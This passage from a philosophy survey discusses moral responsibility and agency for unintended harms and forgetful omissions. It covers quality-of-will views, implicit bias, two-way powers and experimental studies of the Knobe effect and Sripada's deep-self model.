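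Sher can therefore accept that Alessandra loves her dog without changing his verdict. However, a trait can cause harm that does not express it. Alessandra's devotion to her children may have contributed to the dog's collapse, but the collapse does not show that she is devoted to them, and people hardly blame her for that devotion. It is also unclear how much Sher's causal condition excludes. The states that sustain someone's rational activity presumably include ordinary limits on attention, which play a part in almost every lapse. If those limits count, the causal condition excludes few lapses, and Sher must rely mostly on the requirement that the lapse fall below a standard.

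### Björnsson on explaining the harm

In *Explaining away epistemic skepticism about culpability*, Gunnar Björnsson holds that a person is morally to blame for something bad if they cared less than we can properly demand and this explains the bad thing "in a normal way". Caring about something, in his sense, means being disposed to pay attention to information relevant to it and to let that information guide one's actions.

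In one of Björnsson's examples, a man shoves open a door onto a busy corridor and knocks somebody unconscious. He hadn't thought of the danger, though he would have seen it if anyone had raised the question. In another, a man badgers a woman with questions and doesn't notice how distressed she looks. In each case, the man may have missed the danger or the distress because he cares too little about other people. If so, Björnsson thinks the man is to blame, but less than someone who did the same thing knowingly, since that would take a greater lack of care.

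The phrase "in a normal way" excludes cases in which a fault leads to harm in an unusual way. Björnsson imagines an incompetent detective who is making good progress on a case until a colleague, who thinks someone so incompetent doesn't deserve to succeed, sabotages the investigation. The detective's incompetence partly explains why the investigation failed, but it didn't cause the failure in the way incompetence usually does.

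This helps with Victor, the owner who doesn't care about his dog. On Björnsson's account, unlike on the hypothetical tests, it matters why he forgot. He is morally to blame for the dog's collapse if he forgot because the dog means so little to him. If he forgot because of the dispute, he is just as callous, but his callousness isn't why he forgot.

Björnsson allows that circumstances can limit how much care we can demand, even when indifference explains a harm. In Rosen's example, a father in about 1952 saves only for his sons' education, and everyone around him thinks as he does. He does not have to ignore repeated criticism, as a father might today, and it is harder for him to care equally about his daughters without support from others. So his conduct shows less of a fault, and he may deserve less blame.

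Björnsson then changes the story so that some people down the street support higher education for women, but the father dismisses them as communists. If he had cared a little more, he would have gone to talk to them, and their support would have made it easy to go on caring. It still seems harsh to blame him, because only an exceptional person from his background would have taken that first step. Björnsson admits that this case challenges his account, at least if the demands on a person depend only on how hard it is for them to care.

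### The loving owner

Alessandra's case is the hardest because she loves her dog. Nothing in Sher's story supports the objection that she can't really love it. The same problem arises with loving parents who forget a child in a hot car. Philosophers who think blame depends on poor quality of will must either find some fault in how these people care or agree that they are not morally to blame.

Björnsson's earlier answer was that they deserve only "skill blame". He imagines someone who must solve a difficult mathematical problem to disarm a bomb in a crowded building. The person concentrates as hard as they can but makes a stupid mistake, and people die. The person might kick themselves for the mistake and will certainly feel terrible about the deaths, but moral blame seems wrong. In the same paper, he says something similar about Clarke's forgotten milk, provided the lapse was purely a failure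 of memory.

The comparison is less convincing for Alessandra, because the person with the bomb was doing everything they could for the people in the building, while Alessandra was doing nothing for her dog. In *Due Regard*, Björnsson doubts that his earlier answer gets such cases right. He says the people in them do seem to have failed to care enough, or to respond well enough, on that occasion.

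Perhaps nobody is to blame for a very rare lapse, because nobody can be perfectly reliable. Herstein illustrates this with two surgeons, Ed and Ned, who have the same training and skill. Ed almost always performs as well as he can, but Ned sometimes slips. One day each accidentally leaves a clamp inside a patient. Herstein thinks Ned is responsible for his mistake, whereas Ed's is mostly due to the fallibility that all humans share. Alessandra, who has never forgotten the dog before, would be more like Ed. Björnsson objects that the fact that everyone is bound to fail sometimes does not mean that a person could not have avoided a particular failure.

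Björnsson's later solution is to reconsider what it means to care enough. He notes that no instrument measures how much a person cares. We could ask how often Alessandra would have remembered the dog in slightly different circumstances, but we would have to decide which circumstances to include, and the answer might only confirm that she is reliable. He suggests that what counts as caring enough depends on the demands of the practices people take part in. Anyone who keeps a dog, for example, needs enough skill to remember it when it is in a van on a hot day. Alessandra failed to meet this demand, however much she loves the dog. Björnsson leaves open how serious the failure is when a person is generally reliable.

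This allows him to blame Alessandra, but it also changes the complaint against her. Her fault is now that her love for the dog did not affect what she did that afternoon, rather than that she cared too little about it in the ordinary sense. Björnsson therefore prefers to speak of "responsiveness" to values instead of caring or desire. He argues against Arpaly and Schroeder that people's alarm at having neglected someone shows that they strongly wanted to do better. They blame themselves for not responding to the reasons they had, not for lacking the desire. This seems to describe well how Alessandra might feel when she finds the dog. But a demand for enough skill to do certain things in certain circumstances is very close to Raz's idea of a secure competence, and it is no longer obvious that poor quality of will is what makes the lapse hers.

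### Implicit bias

Implicit bias raises the opposite problem. Alessandra's good attitude failed to affect her conduct, whereas an implicit bias is a tendency that affects a person's conduct even though it conflicts with what they sincerely believe.

Suppose Paul interviews people for jobs. He believes that race has nothing to do with how well someone can do the work, yet he gives black applicants slightly lower marks than equally qualified white applicants. When a white applicant pauses before answering, Paul thinks she is choosing her words, but when a black applicant pauses, he thinks she doesn't know the answer. As a result, he rejects a well-qualified black applicant. He rejected her intentionally, so on Davidson's test the rejection was his action. It is less clear whether the unfairness of the rejection is attributable to him, because he neither intended it nor knew about it.

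Neil Levy argues in *Neither Fish nor Fowl* (2015) that implicit attitudes are too fragmented to show where a person stands. He holds that they are more than simple associations but fall short of beliefs. Beliefs generally combine with a person's other beliefs and change in response to evidence. If Paul believed that an applicant was dishonest, he would draw other conclusions from this, and he would change his mind if he learned that he had confused her with someone else. Implicit attitudes, according to Levy, affect only some inferences and respond to some evidence but not to much of the rest.

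Levy also thinks consciousness is important because people who are aware of what is influencing them can compare it with everything else they believe and value. Paul did not realise why he was giving the applicant a low mark. If he had, his belief in equality would have led him to correct the mark.

Smith replies that people can treat something as a reason without being aware of it, even while they consciously judge that it is not one. Someone with egalitarian views may still treat a person's race as a reason not to trust or hire them. Smith thinks it makes perfect sense to demand a justification from her, because the beliefs she professes don't determine what she treats as a reason. Paul's conflicting attitudes don't help him either. Smith says that someone who fears spiders but sincerely claims they are not dangerous is answerable for both the fear and the belief.

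Huckleberry Finn's case supports Smith. If Huck deserves credit for an attitude that conflicts with his moral beliefs, it seems inconsistent to say that Paul's bias cannot count against him because it conflicts with his. Levy could answer that Huck's regard for Jim isn't fragmented, because it affects what he notices, what he feels guilty about and what he plans to do. But some biases also affect a person in many ways. If Paul also finds it harder to believe what black colleagues tell him, and remembers their mistakes for longer, then Levy's argument is weak. It is much stronger if the bias shows up only as a small difference in marks at the end of a tiring day.

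Smith makes her own exception for genuine phobias, for which she does not hold people morally responsible. If Paul's bias would persist however thoroughly he reconsidered his reasons, it would begin to look like a phobia. Smith and Levy both need to know how far the bias responds to reasons, so they may disagree less about how to judge a particular person than their theories suggest.

Ordinary practice doesn't settle the dispute. King (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, observes that we often excuse behaviour because it was unconscious, but we also think that what people do spontaneously can reveal more about them than their careful, deliberate actions.

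Sher would ask whether the bias is one of the dispositions that make Paul who he is, and whether Paul had evidence of it that he should have recognised. Björnsson's account focuses on whether Paul cares enough about treating people fairly. Suppose his employer shows him the pattern in his marks, and he can't be bothered to ask for applications with the names removed. His lack of concern would then help explain the unfair decisions he makes afterwards, even if Levy is right that the bias itself doesn't express his values.

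### Which faults count

Quality-of-will views seem to suit omissions well, since an attitude can show in what someone fails to do. But philosophers who hold these views still have to say which kinds of mistake count as faults of the will, and so make someone a proper target of moral blame rather than criticism of their memory or arithmetic. *Unwitting Omissions, Mistakes and Responsibility* (2021) describes this as an important gap.

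The chapter proposes to fill the gap with Raz's principle that we are responsible for what results from the working of our rational powers, whether they succeed or fail. This requires specifying which powers are relevant, because solving mathematical problems presumably uses rational powers too. The chapter identifies them through a special feature of moral norms, which is that people can't escape them by losing interest, as they can escape the rules of chess by not playing. It argues that moral norms bind us inescapably because we have certain rational powers, and that moral blame responds to the failure of those same powers.

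This gives a plausible account of the person who failed to disarm the bomb. People who are bad at mathematics have the same moral obligations as anyone else, so mathematical ability is not one of the powers that make moral norms binding. Alessandra failed to apply what she knew to what she was doing. Someone who could never apply their knowledge in this way would be unable to look after anyone, so the ability to do so is a good candidate for one of the relevant powers. Her lapse could then be a moral fault even though she loves the dog.

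The forgotten birthday is less clear because, as with Alessandra's secure competence, the answer depends on how we describe what went wrong. If the relevant power is the ability to keep other people's interests in mind, forgetting a birthday is a failure of it, but if the power is only memory for dates, it seems no more relevant to morality than mathematical ability.

Greenberg also combines quality of will with Raz's principle, but he treats quality of will as a further condition of blame, which is why he does not blame Alessandra. The chapter uses Raz's principle to explain what a fault of the will is, which makes it possible to blame her. But if the chapter is right, people can have a fault of the will even when nothing is wrong with their attitudes towards anyone.

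A related dispute is about what people should have known. *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* argues that people are to blame for wrongdoing they are unaware of only if they should have known it was wrong, and that this condition is not superfluous. Björnsson, in *Explaining (away) the epistemic condition on moral responsibility*, claims that quality of will already explains why ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known better. This works well for the man who shoves open the door, since he would probably have thought of the danger if he had cared more about other people. But Alessandra already cared about her dog, and she still should have known it was in danger. What she was capable of and what she owed the dog are a more natural explanation of what she should have known.

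### Agency or a basis for judging someone

Suppose the forgetful friend missed the birthday because she has stopped caring. The other person then has reason to hold her indifference against her, but it does not follow that forgetting was something she did.

Björnsson's account requires that some feature of the person explain what happened, and the person need not be responsible for having that feature. He intends the account to cover omissions, and also events that are not exercises of agency, so it does not imply that unintended harm is an exercise of agency. Sher's causal condition does not establish agency either. An anxious man may sweat through an interview because of a trait that helps to make him who he is, but sweating is not something he does.

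Arpaly's account is closer to a theory of action, at least when she writes about people like Huck. Protecting Jim is an action, and Arpaly wants to know what moved Huck to do it. But the friend did not forget for a reason, so there is no similar action to explain.

Smith makes the strongest claim about agency, because she thinks of evaluative judgement as a kind of activity. *Responsibility for Self*, a thesis that defends her rational relations view, goes further and treats the conditions for attributing attitudes and actions to people as the subject of a theory of agency. On this approach, showing that the friend is answerable for forgetting is enough to show that she exercised agency.

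This is a broader sense of "agency" than most philosophers of action use. Many fears and beliefs also reflect people's judgements, so having them would be an exercise of agency. Smith can say that people are active in holding such attitudes because they can reconsider the reasons for them. But a person who can reconsider an attitude may never do so, and Schmitt would still doubt that there is anything between choosing an attitude and merely undergoing it.

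Another objection is that views like Smith's can identify bad people but not blameworthy ones. Smith (2006), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, replies that her view leaves limited room for this distinction, and that this counts in its favour. Even if she is right, this shows only that the friend may deserve blame for what her forgetting reveals. Someone could accept that without thinking that the forgetting was an action.

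Agency is easier to find in some versions of the story than in others. The friend may have noticed the date, felt slightly reluctant to call, and turned to something else before giving it much thought. In that case, turning away was something she did, even if she forgot the birthday a moment later. Or the date may never have come to mind, because she no longer cares enough to remember it. Her indifference explains the omission in both versions, but in the second it is hard to point to anything she was doing when she forgot.

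## When a disposition is exercised and when it is merely triggered

A glass that falls on a stone floor and breaks manifests its fragility, but breaking isn't something the glass does. The friend who forgot a birthday because she no longer cared also manifested a disposition. If her forgetting was an exercise of agency, something other than an intention to forget must distinguish it from the breaking of the glass.

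Anything that has a disposition can manifest it, but someone exercises a disposition only if manifesting it is something they do. Philosophers who don't require an intention for this have to explain what else makes a manifestation an exercise.

### Acting as causing

In *Agents and Their Actions*, Maria Alvarez and John Hyman hold that to act is to cause an event, so inanimate things act too. A glass that breaks merely undergoes the breaking, but acid that dissolves zinc acts on the zinc. Richard Taylor had objected that it is never up to the acid whether the zinc dissolves. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid can't choose whether to use its power. In their view, the acid is an agent because it has the power and uses it. Human beings can also choose, and can do so for reasons, but this makes intentional agency a special kind of agency and not the only kind.

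On this view, a person can do harm without doing anything intentionally. Forgetting is still a difficult case. A cook who forgets to take a sauce off the hob burns it, or at least lets it burn. Alvarez and Hyman say that the forgetting is not an action, but they leave open whether letting the sauce burn could amount to causing it to burn, which may depend on the person's duties. They accept that when it is unclear whether someone caused something, it is equally unclear whether that person acted. Alessandra had a duty to look after her dog, so she may have caused its collapse, or she may only have let it happen.

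Even if Alessandra did cause the harm, being a cause would not distinguish her from the acid. We criticise her and not the acid, so if agency is to explain the criticism, it must require more than causation.

### What a whole person does

Many parts of the human body also cause events. Bone marrow makes blood cells, for example, but the person does not make them. According to Hyman's later proposal, discussed in Bianchi's *On Action and Integration* (2025), an action belongs to the whole human being when it results from the motor and cognitive systems working together. His examples include ducking to avoid a blow, shifting one's weight to keep one's balance, talking in one's sleep and crying out in pain. None of these seems to require an intention.

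Bianchi objects that people can do sums in their heads, apparently without using their motor system, and so prefers to appeal to executive functions, as Hirstein, Sifferd and Fagan do.

People sometimes jiggle a foot or twist a strand of hair absent-mindedly. Brian O'Shaughnessy called such movements "sub-intentional acts". The person has no reason for the movement and doesn't notice it, so it is not intentional under any description. Helen Steward still counts it as an action, because the person could stop it at any moment and so controls whether it continues.

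Suppose a woman in a waiting room jiggles her foot and kicks over a cup of hot tea, which scalds a toddler. On Davidson's test, kicking over the cup was not her action, but knocking it over while reaching for a magazine would have been. It is hard to believe that this difference determines whether she did something or something happened to her, since she would say "I knocked it over" in both cases.

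A follower of Davidson might say that she was moving her foot intentionally, to relieve her boredom. But Carruthers (2025) argues in *Illusions of Intentionality* that we wrongly take many habitual, skilled and emotional actions, including our own, to be intentional because explanations in terms of beliefs and desires come to us so easily. Elisabeth Pacherie thinks that philosophers who start from intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

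### The power to refrain

Oxygen and water will rust iron whenever the three come together. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine concludes that inanimate things manifest their powers but cannot exert them, because they cannot refrain from manifesting them. A person who can raise an arm can also leave it where it is. The essay treats this "two-way power" as the mark of an agent and attributes it to many animals as well. A dog, for example, can decide whether to urinate now or run after a stick.

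Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, continues to allow that inanimate things are agents, but makes a two-way power the mark of human agency. She contrasts this power with hearing. If a sound is loud enough and my ears are working, I will hear it, and this is not up to me, whereas opening a door is up to me, provided I have the ability and the opportunity.

A person can exercise agency in causing harm without having a two-way power to bring about the harm itself. Alvarez imagines someone who presses a button and unwittingly starts a war. They had no power to choose whether to start a war, because they did not know that the button would start one, but they had the power to press the button or not. Starting the war was therefore an unintentional exercise of their agency.

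When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks out, Alvarez attributes the kick to a system inside the patient rather than to the patient. Blinking and ducking are closer to being the person's own, to the extent that people can suppress them. She thinks people with compulsions can still refrain. People who wash their hands compulsively often do it with great care and will stop if they see a reason to. Their treatment often consists of gradually getting used to not washing, which would be impossible if they could not refrain.

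Some philosophers doubt that anyone has two-way powers. If the state of my brain already settles whether my arm will rise, it may seem that I never have a power either to raise it or not to. Alvarez replies that some accounts of ability are compatible with determinism and still leave it up to me whether I raise my arm. In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward (2020) discusses a different problem, raised by Kim Frost. If a single description covers both raising the arm and not raising it, the power seems to have only one kind of manifestation, but if none does, there seem to be two one-way powers. Steward suggests that we may have to give up or amend the assumption behind this dilemma, that we identify a power by what it is a power to do.

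In John Locke's example, a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he longs to talk to and happily stays, not knowing that the door is locked. This looks like a counterexample because he couldn't have left, yet staying seems to be something he does. Alvarez answers that the man's agency lies in choosing to stay, and that he could have chosen to leave, even though he would have failed. This reply is harder to apply to unintended omissions. If someone had locked the school while Alessandra was arguing, she too would have been unable to leave, but she never chose to stay away from her dog.

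Forgetting raises a further difficulty, because remembering is more like hearing than like opening a door. The thought of the dog either comes to Alessandra or it doesn't. She had a two-way power to walk to the van, but not to think of doing so. Alvarez says that someone who forgets to feed a hamster can unintentionally cause its death, but she finds it unclear whether not feeding it was an instance of agency.

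### Responsiveness to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do not require the person to have been able to do otherwise. In Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones, Jones could not have avoided killing Smith but did it for his own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look only at the process that actually produced the conduct, which they call a mechanism. They imagine the same mechanism operating when the person has a good reason to do something else. The person must be able to recognise such reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons, and must act on at least one of them in some possible situation.

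Fischer and Ravizza set a weaker condition for acting on reasons because they think that someone who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. Alfred Mele's counterexample is an agoraphobic who hasn't left his house for years. He would leave if it were on fire, but he can't bring himself to attend his daughter's wedding next door. He satisfies the condition, yet it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a fire would set off a different mechanism, but they have no general rule for telling one mechanism from another.

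Whether habitual action responds to reasons can depend on what we count as part of the mechanism that produces it. Di Nucci's driver was going to the airport but turned towards his office out of habit. He would have gone straight on if a barrier had blocked the turning. If the mechanism includes his watching the road, it responds to reasons such as the barrier. If it is only his habit of turning at that junction, it did not respond even to the excellent reason he had not to turn that day.

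The condition is also more plausible for responsibility than for agency. A person who could never see an animal's suffering as a reason for anything might not be morally responsible for neglecting a dog. But if that person drove off with the dog's lead caught in the car door, driving off would still be something they did.

### Integration with other attitudes

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), hold that people deserve more credit or blame for an action if the attitudes behind it fit well with their other beliefs and desires. Levy relies on a similar idea in his argument about implicit bias. Frankfurt's earlier account is based only on people's desires about their own desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone "identifies" with a desire if they want to have it and want it to move them to act.

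All these accounts can explain why a phobia seems foreign to the person who has it. A man terrified of dogs may know that a particular puppy is harmless and wish he could stroke it. But people also act on attitudes that don't fit with anything else about them. David Velleman argued that a causal theory like Davidson's leaves out the agent, since people can disown any of the motives that cause their actions. Mele replies that an agent who acts on a disowned motive still takes part in the action, though in a defective way.

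Mele seems to be right about this. Suppose a gentle, patient teacher has slept badly and makes a sarcastic remark in class that leaves a pupil miserable for a week. The teacher disapproves of sarcasm and didn't want to hurt anyone. It was still the teacher who hurt the pupil, although one bad morning is poor evidence of the teacher's character. Integration is therefore more plausible as a condition for judging someone's character than as a condition of agency.

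### Correction through criticism

Unlike a glass that falls, the teacher can learn from what happens, in this case from the pupil's reaction. In *Intelligent Capacities*, Victoria McGeer develops this kind of contrast from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, by Kasirzadeh and McGeer, explains it in detail before applying it to machines.

Objects have their dispositions without practising. A glass is fragile simply because of its molecular structure. People and animals have to acquire their abilities through practice, by trying something and adjusting what they do based on the result. They also have to keep practising. A second language, for example, fades if its speaker never uses it.

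Ryle distinguished two kinds of acquired ability, habits and skills. Habits come from drill, and each performance copies the last. Training in a skill uses criticism and example to develop the learner's own judgement. Skilled drivers adapt to ice and diversions and keep learning from their mistakes. They must be ready to notice when something is going wrong, and this readiness resembles Frankfurt's idea of guidance.

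This explains why it makes sense to complain to a careless driver. The complaint may change how they drive, and earlier complaints helped shape how they drive now. It is less clear that habits should rank below skills. In *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, Huffermann uses research on motor control to argue that Ryle was right to place habits on a continuum with intelligent behaviour but wrong to say that they fall short of it.

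Kasirzadeh and McGeer concede that neural tinkering could in principle produce an ability without any practice, although in living creatures the ability would still fade with disuse. People who no longer listen to criticism pose a more serious problem. Suppose Victor's friends have told him for years that he neglects his dog, and he ignores them every time. If his conduct were his own only to the extent that he takes criticism in, he could disown the neglect by ignoring his friends. McGeer could answer that Victor can still learn from what they say, just as a skilled driver who ignores advice can still follow it.

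### The right history

In another of Mele's examples, Beth is an easy-going philosopher whose dean wishes she worked as hard as her colleague Ann. One night, the dean's brainwashers give Beth Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth now works long hours and, when she thinks about it, approves of doing so. Mele denies that she is autonomous in the way Ann is, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life. Frankfurt disagrees because he thinks autonomy depends on whether people identify with their desires, however they acquired them.

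Suppose someone did this to a kind dog owner, who woke up as indifferent as Victor and left his dog in a hot van that afternoon. It seems unfair to blame him for his indifference. But he has the same abilities as Victor and would respond to the same reasons, so it is hard to see why his leaving the dog should be less of an action than Victor's.

The manipulated dog owner acts on an attitude that somebody else gave him. If the manipulator had instead controlled the owner's movements, those movements would not be the owner's actions. Di Nucci said the same about Black and Jones, and Alvarez takes this view of such cases too.

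An exact copy of Victor, created that morning, would have no personal history. Mele can accept that the copy is an agent, because he requires only that nothing has bypassed the person's capacities. Fischer and Ravizza think a person must also have taken responsibility for the mechanism behind their conduct, usually while growing up, by coming to see themselves as a fair target for other people's reactions. The copy has not had time to do this.

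### Four dispositions compared

The table applies the five conditions to a patient whose leg knocks over a nurse's tray when a doctor's tap makes it kick, a man with a dog phobia who knocks over a child while running from a puppy, Di Nucci's driver, and Victor, on the assumption that nobody has manipulated any of the four.

| Disposition | Power to refrain | Responsive to reasons | Fits other attitudes | Open to criticism | Right history |
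|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | No | No | No | No | Not manipulated |
| Phobia | Yes, for Alvarez | Barely | No | Slowly, with treatment | Not manipulated |
| Habit | Yes | Yes, if it includes watching the road | Usually | Yes | Not manipulated |
| Settled indifference | Yes | To some reasons | Yes | Yes, if he can still learn | Not manipulated |

An ordinary history helps to rule out cases like Beth's, but it doesn't turn a reflex into an action. The phobia raises a different problem, because the man runs away intentionally. On Davidson's test, knocking the child over is therefore his action, even though his fear fits badly with his beliefs and hardly responds to reasons. This again suggests that some of the conditions are about blame or character rather than agency.

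The habit and the indifference can meet all five conditions, although neither the driver nor Victor intended any harm. If Victor forgot because of his indifference, his lapse would also meet Sher's requirement that a lapse come from the traits that make someone who they are. Alessandra's case is harder. She was able to go to the van, she responds to reasons, her concern for the dog fits her other attitudes, and she would certainly learn from what happened. But these abilities and attitudes failed to operate that afternoon, so the five conditions face the same difficulty with her case as Raz's account does.

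### Whether intention comes back

Most of the conditions do not require an intention at the time of the harm. Frankfurt's version of integration comes close to requiring one, because it requires a desire about which desires to act on, but Arpaly and Schroeder's version does not. Kasirzadeh and McGeer place the intention earlier, during practice, which they describe as intentionally producing approximations of an ability and then improving them. This description fits a learner driver better than it fits Victor, who never practised being indifferent.

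The power to refrain is the most likely to bring intention back. Alvarez says something is up to us if our choice determines whether we do it. If an omission is an exercise of agency only when the person chose it, then Alessandra's was not, and choice plays the role that intention played for Davidson. If the ability and opportunity to do the thing are enough, no choice is necessary, but then we exercise agency in failing to do every one of the countless things we could be doing at any moment.

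Alvarez's remarks about causing things by not acting suggest a way to narrow this down. She thinks whether someone has caused something in this way depends partly on their duties and roles, and on what others can normally expect of them. For example, the owner caused the hamster's death by forgetting to feed it, but a neighbour with a spare key did not, even though the neighbour could also have fed it.

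## How people judge unintended harm

Many arguments about unintended harm depend on judgements about particular cases. Clarke expects readers to agree that Bob is to blame for not moving his car, and Sher expects them to blame Alessandra in his own example. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and psychologists have tested expectations like these by describing cases to members of the public and asking what they think.

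### The chairman and the environment

The best-known experiment is about harm that the agent foresees but doesn't aim at. Philosophers disagreed about whether anyone can bring about such a side effect intentionally. Bratman's theory sometimes allows it, but Alfred Mele had denied it. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the help version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care at all about that.

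Of the people who read the harm version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help version said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends his squad up a hill without caring what happens to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he did this intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, only 30% said so. Psychologists call this asymmetry the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. Knobe also asked people to rate how much blame or praise the agent deserved, from 0 to 6. Over both experiments, the average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. Mele gave up his view after reading an earlier version of the paper.

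Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional, a wider gap than in almost any earlier study. The gap was wider among managers and narrower among first-generation immigrants, but did not vary with personality. They conclude that there is almost certainly no single true explanation of the effect. This seems too strong, because one process could produce gaps of different sizes in people who make different assumptions about company chairmen.

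At least one paper, the Persian-language *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the Replicability of the Knobe Effect"), reports not finding the effect in any of the sixteen stories it tested with 416 Iranian students. Only 26 students read each story, so the result needs checking with a larger sample.

The German survey also shows that people can blame the chairman without thinking he did harm intentionally. Of the 1,152 people who read the harm version, 110 said that he did not harm the environment intentionally. On a scale from 1 (no blame) to 6, they gave him an average of 3.7, while those who thought he had acted intentionally gave him 5.3. The 110 may have blamed him for not caring or for going ahead when he knew what would happen, but the survey doesn't show which.

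None of these studies tested whether people see harming the environment as something the chairman did. The question "Did the chairman intentionally harm the environment?" presupposes that he harmed it. On Davidson's test, he was the agent of the harm in one story and the help in the other, because he intentionally started the programme in both. The asymmetry therefore doesn't show that people see him as more of an agent when the outcome is bad.

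### The deep-self explanation

Knobe's explanation is that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad. In *The Deep Self Model and asymmetries in folk judgments about intentional action*, Sripada (2010) explains these judgements without relying on moral judgement. He thinks people distinguish the passing desires and intentions that directly cause an action from the lasting values behind them, which he calls the agent's deep self. They call an outcome intentional if it fits those values. People who read that the chairman doesn't care about the environment conclude that he is against it, so harming it fits his values and helping it does not.

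Sripada's account resembles quality-of-will theories because it connects the harm to a lasting attitude. But Sripada describes how people use the word "intentionally", while Arpaly and Smith argue about what makes someone blameworthy or answerable.

Sripada and Sara Konrath tested the explanation on 240 students at the University of Michigan, as Rose, Livengood and colleagues (2012) report in *Deep trouble for the deep self*. Each student read one version of the chairman story and said how much they agreed that he had acted intentionally. They also rated how good or bad the outcome was, how moral the chairman was, what his attitude to the environment was, and how likely he was to bring about similar outcomes in other situations. Sripada and Konrath then used a path model, a statistical model of which answers influence which others.

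Knobe's explanation predicts that people's ratings of the outcome influence their judgements of intention. The psychologist Mark Alicke's explanation is that people want to justify blaming someone they disapprove of, which predicts that their ratings of the chairman's morals influence those judgements. Sripada's explanation predicts that neither rating has an influence, and that the chairman's attitude and how he would behave elsewhere do. The models that Sripada and Konrath settled on fit all of Sripada's predictions.

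Rose and colleagues reanalysed the same data and raised three objections:

- Sripada and Konrath had compared only a few of the possible models. A computer search of the alternatives found two that fitted better, and in both of them the judgement of intention influenced the judgement of attitude. On this reading, people first decide that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and then infer that he must be against it. The search could not settle the direction of influence between intention and how he would behave elsewhere.
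- The original models fitted well mainly because of the part in which moral ratings had no influence. The part about the chairman's attitude and future behaviour narrowly failed a standard test when Rose and colleagues examined it separately.
- If attitude and future behaviour were two independent influences, ratings of them should have been unrelated among students who read the same version. They were related.

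Sripada could reply to the last objection that both questions measure one thing, people's idea of the chairman's deep self. Rose and colleagues accept that this reply is possible, but think it would be a new theory that the data can't test. Their own results don't support Knobe's explanation either, since the part of the model that left out moral influence fitted the data very well. Shepard (2011), in *Normative Judgments, 'Deep Self' Judgments, and Intentional Action*, criticised Sripada and Konrath's methods on other grounds. After correcting for these problems, he found that moral judgements still made a difference beyond what people thought about the chairman's dispositions.

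### Changing the chairman's values

The path models are all attempts to infer causal influence from correlations between people's answers. Changing the story is more informative. In *Mental state attributions and the side-effect effect*, Sripada (2011) gave 450 people stories in which the chairman's programme either helps a neighbouring organisation or forces it to close. The organisation was a charity that cleans up polluted parks, a chemical company that pollutes them, or an abortion clinic.

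The chemical company is the best test because participants thought closing it was, on the whole, a good thing. If people call side effects intentional because they are bad, participants should not have said that the chairman harmed the company intentionally. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average agreement was 0.6 that he harmed it intentionally and −1.4 that he helped it intentionally. They also thought his values were opposed to the company, as the deep-self explanation requires. Across the three pairs of stories, ratings of his values accounted statistically for 41% to 62% of the gap between the harm and help ratings, and ratings of how bad the outcome was did not account for it. But 0.6 is only weak agreement, and the gap was a third smaller than with the charity, so moral considerations may still have some influence.

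In *Testing Sripada's Deep Self Model*, Cova and Naar changed the chairman's attitude instead. In one story, he chooses between two equally profitable programmes and picks the one that also helps the environment, although nobody could ever prove that his company was responsible. Of 25 participants, 80% said that he helped the environment intentionally, as Sripada would predict. In another story, the chairman has campaigned for the environment and asks for a less harmful programme. He learns that it would cut profits to a quarter and sadly approves the harmful one. Sripada's explanation predicts that people will call this harm unintentional, but 76% of another 25 participants called it intentional, including 14 of the 16 who rated the chairman as pro-environment.

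| Story | Prediction if badness matters | Prediction if deep values matter | Participants' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent chairman harms the environment | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Indifferent chairman helps the environment | Not intentional | Not intentional | Not intentional |
| Indifferent chairman harms a polluter | Not intentional | Intentional | Intentional, but only weakly |
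| Caring chairman helps the environment | Not intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Reluctant chairman harms the environment | Intentional | Not intentional | Intentional |

Sripada could say that the reluctant chairman showed what he really values by choosing profit. But anyone who knowingly causes harm for profit shows their values in the same way, so this reply would make the explanation very hard to test.

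Another of Cova and Naar's experiments used a case unrelated to morality. A chairman has an apple tree cut down to make room for a bigger building, saying he doesn't care about the tree. In one version, he played in the tree as a child and has always enjoyed looking at it, and 78% of participants leaned towards saying he had it cut down intentionally. In the other version, he has always hated the tree, and only 29% did. If these judgments depended on whether the outcome fit his values, the second percentage should have been higher.

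Perhaps people call an effect intentional if the agent welcomes it or knowingly accepts it despite a reason not to. This would fit the apple tree as well as the stories in the table. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, defend the related idea that breaking a norm is evidence about a person's state of mind. Someone who knowingly breaks a norm reveals that it didn't stop them, which is more than we learn from someone who does what everyone approves of. *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?* reports six experiments that found the effect even with some norms about what people usually do, rather than what they ought to do.

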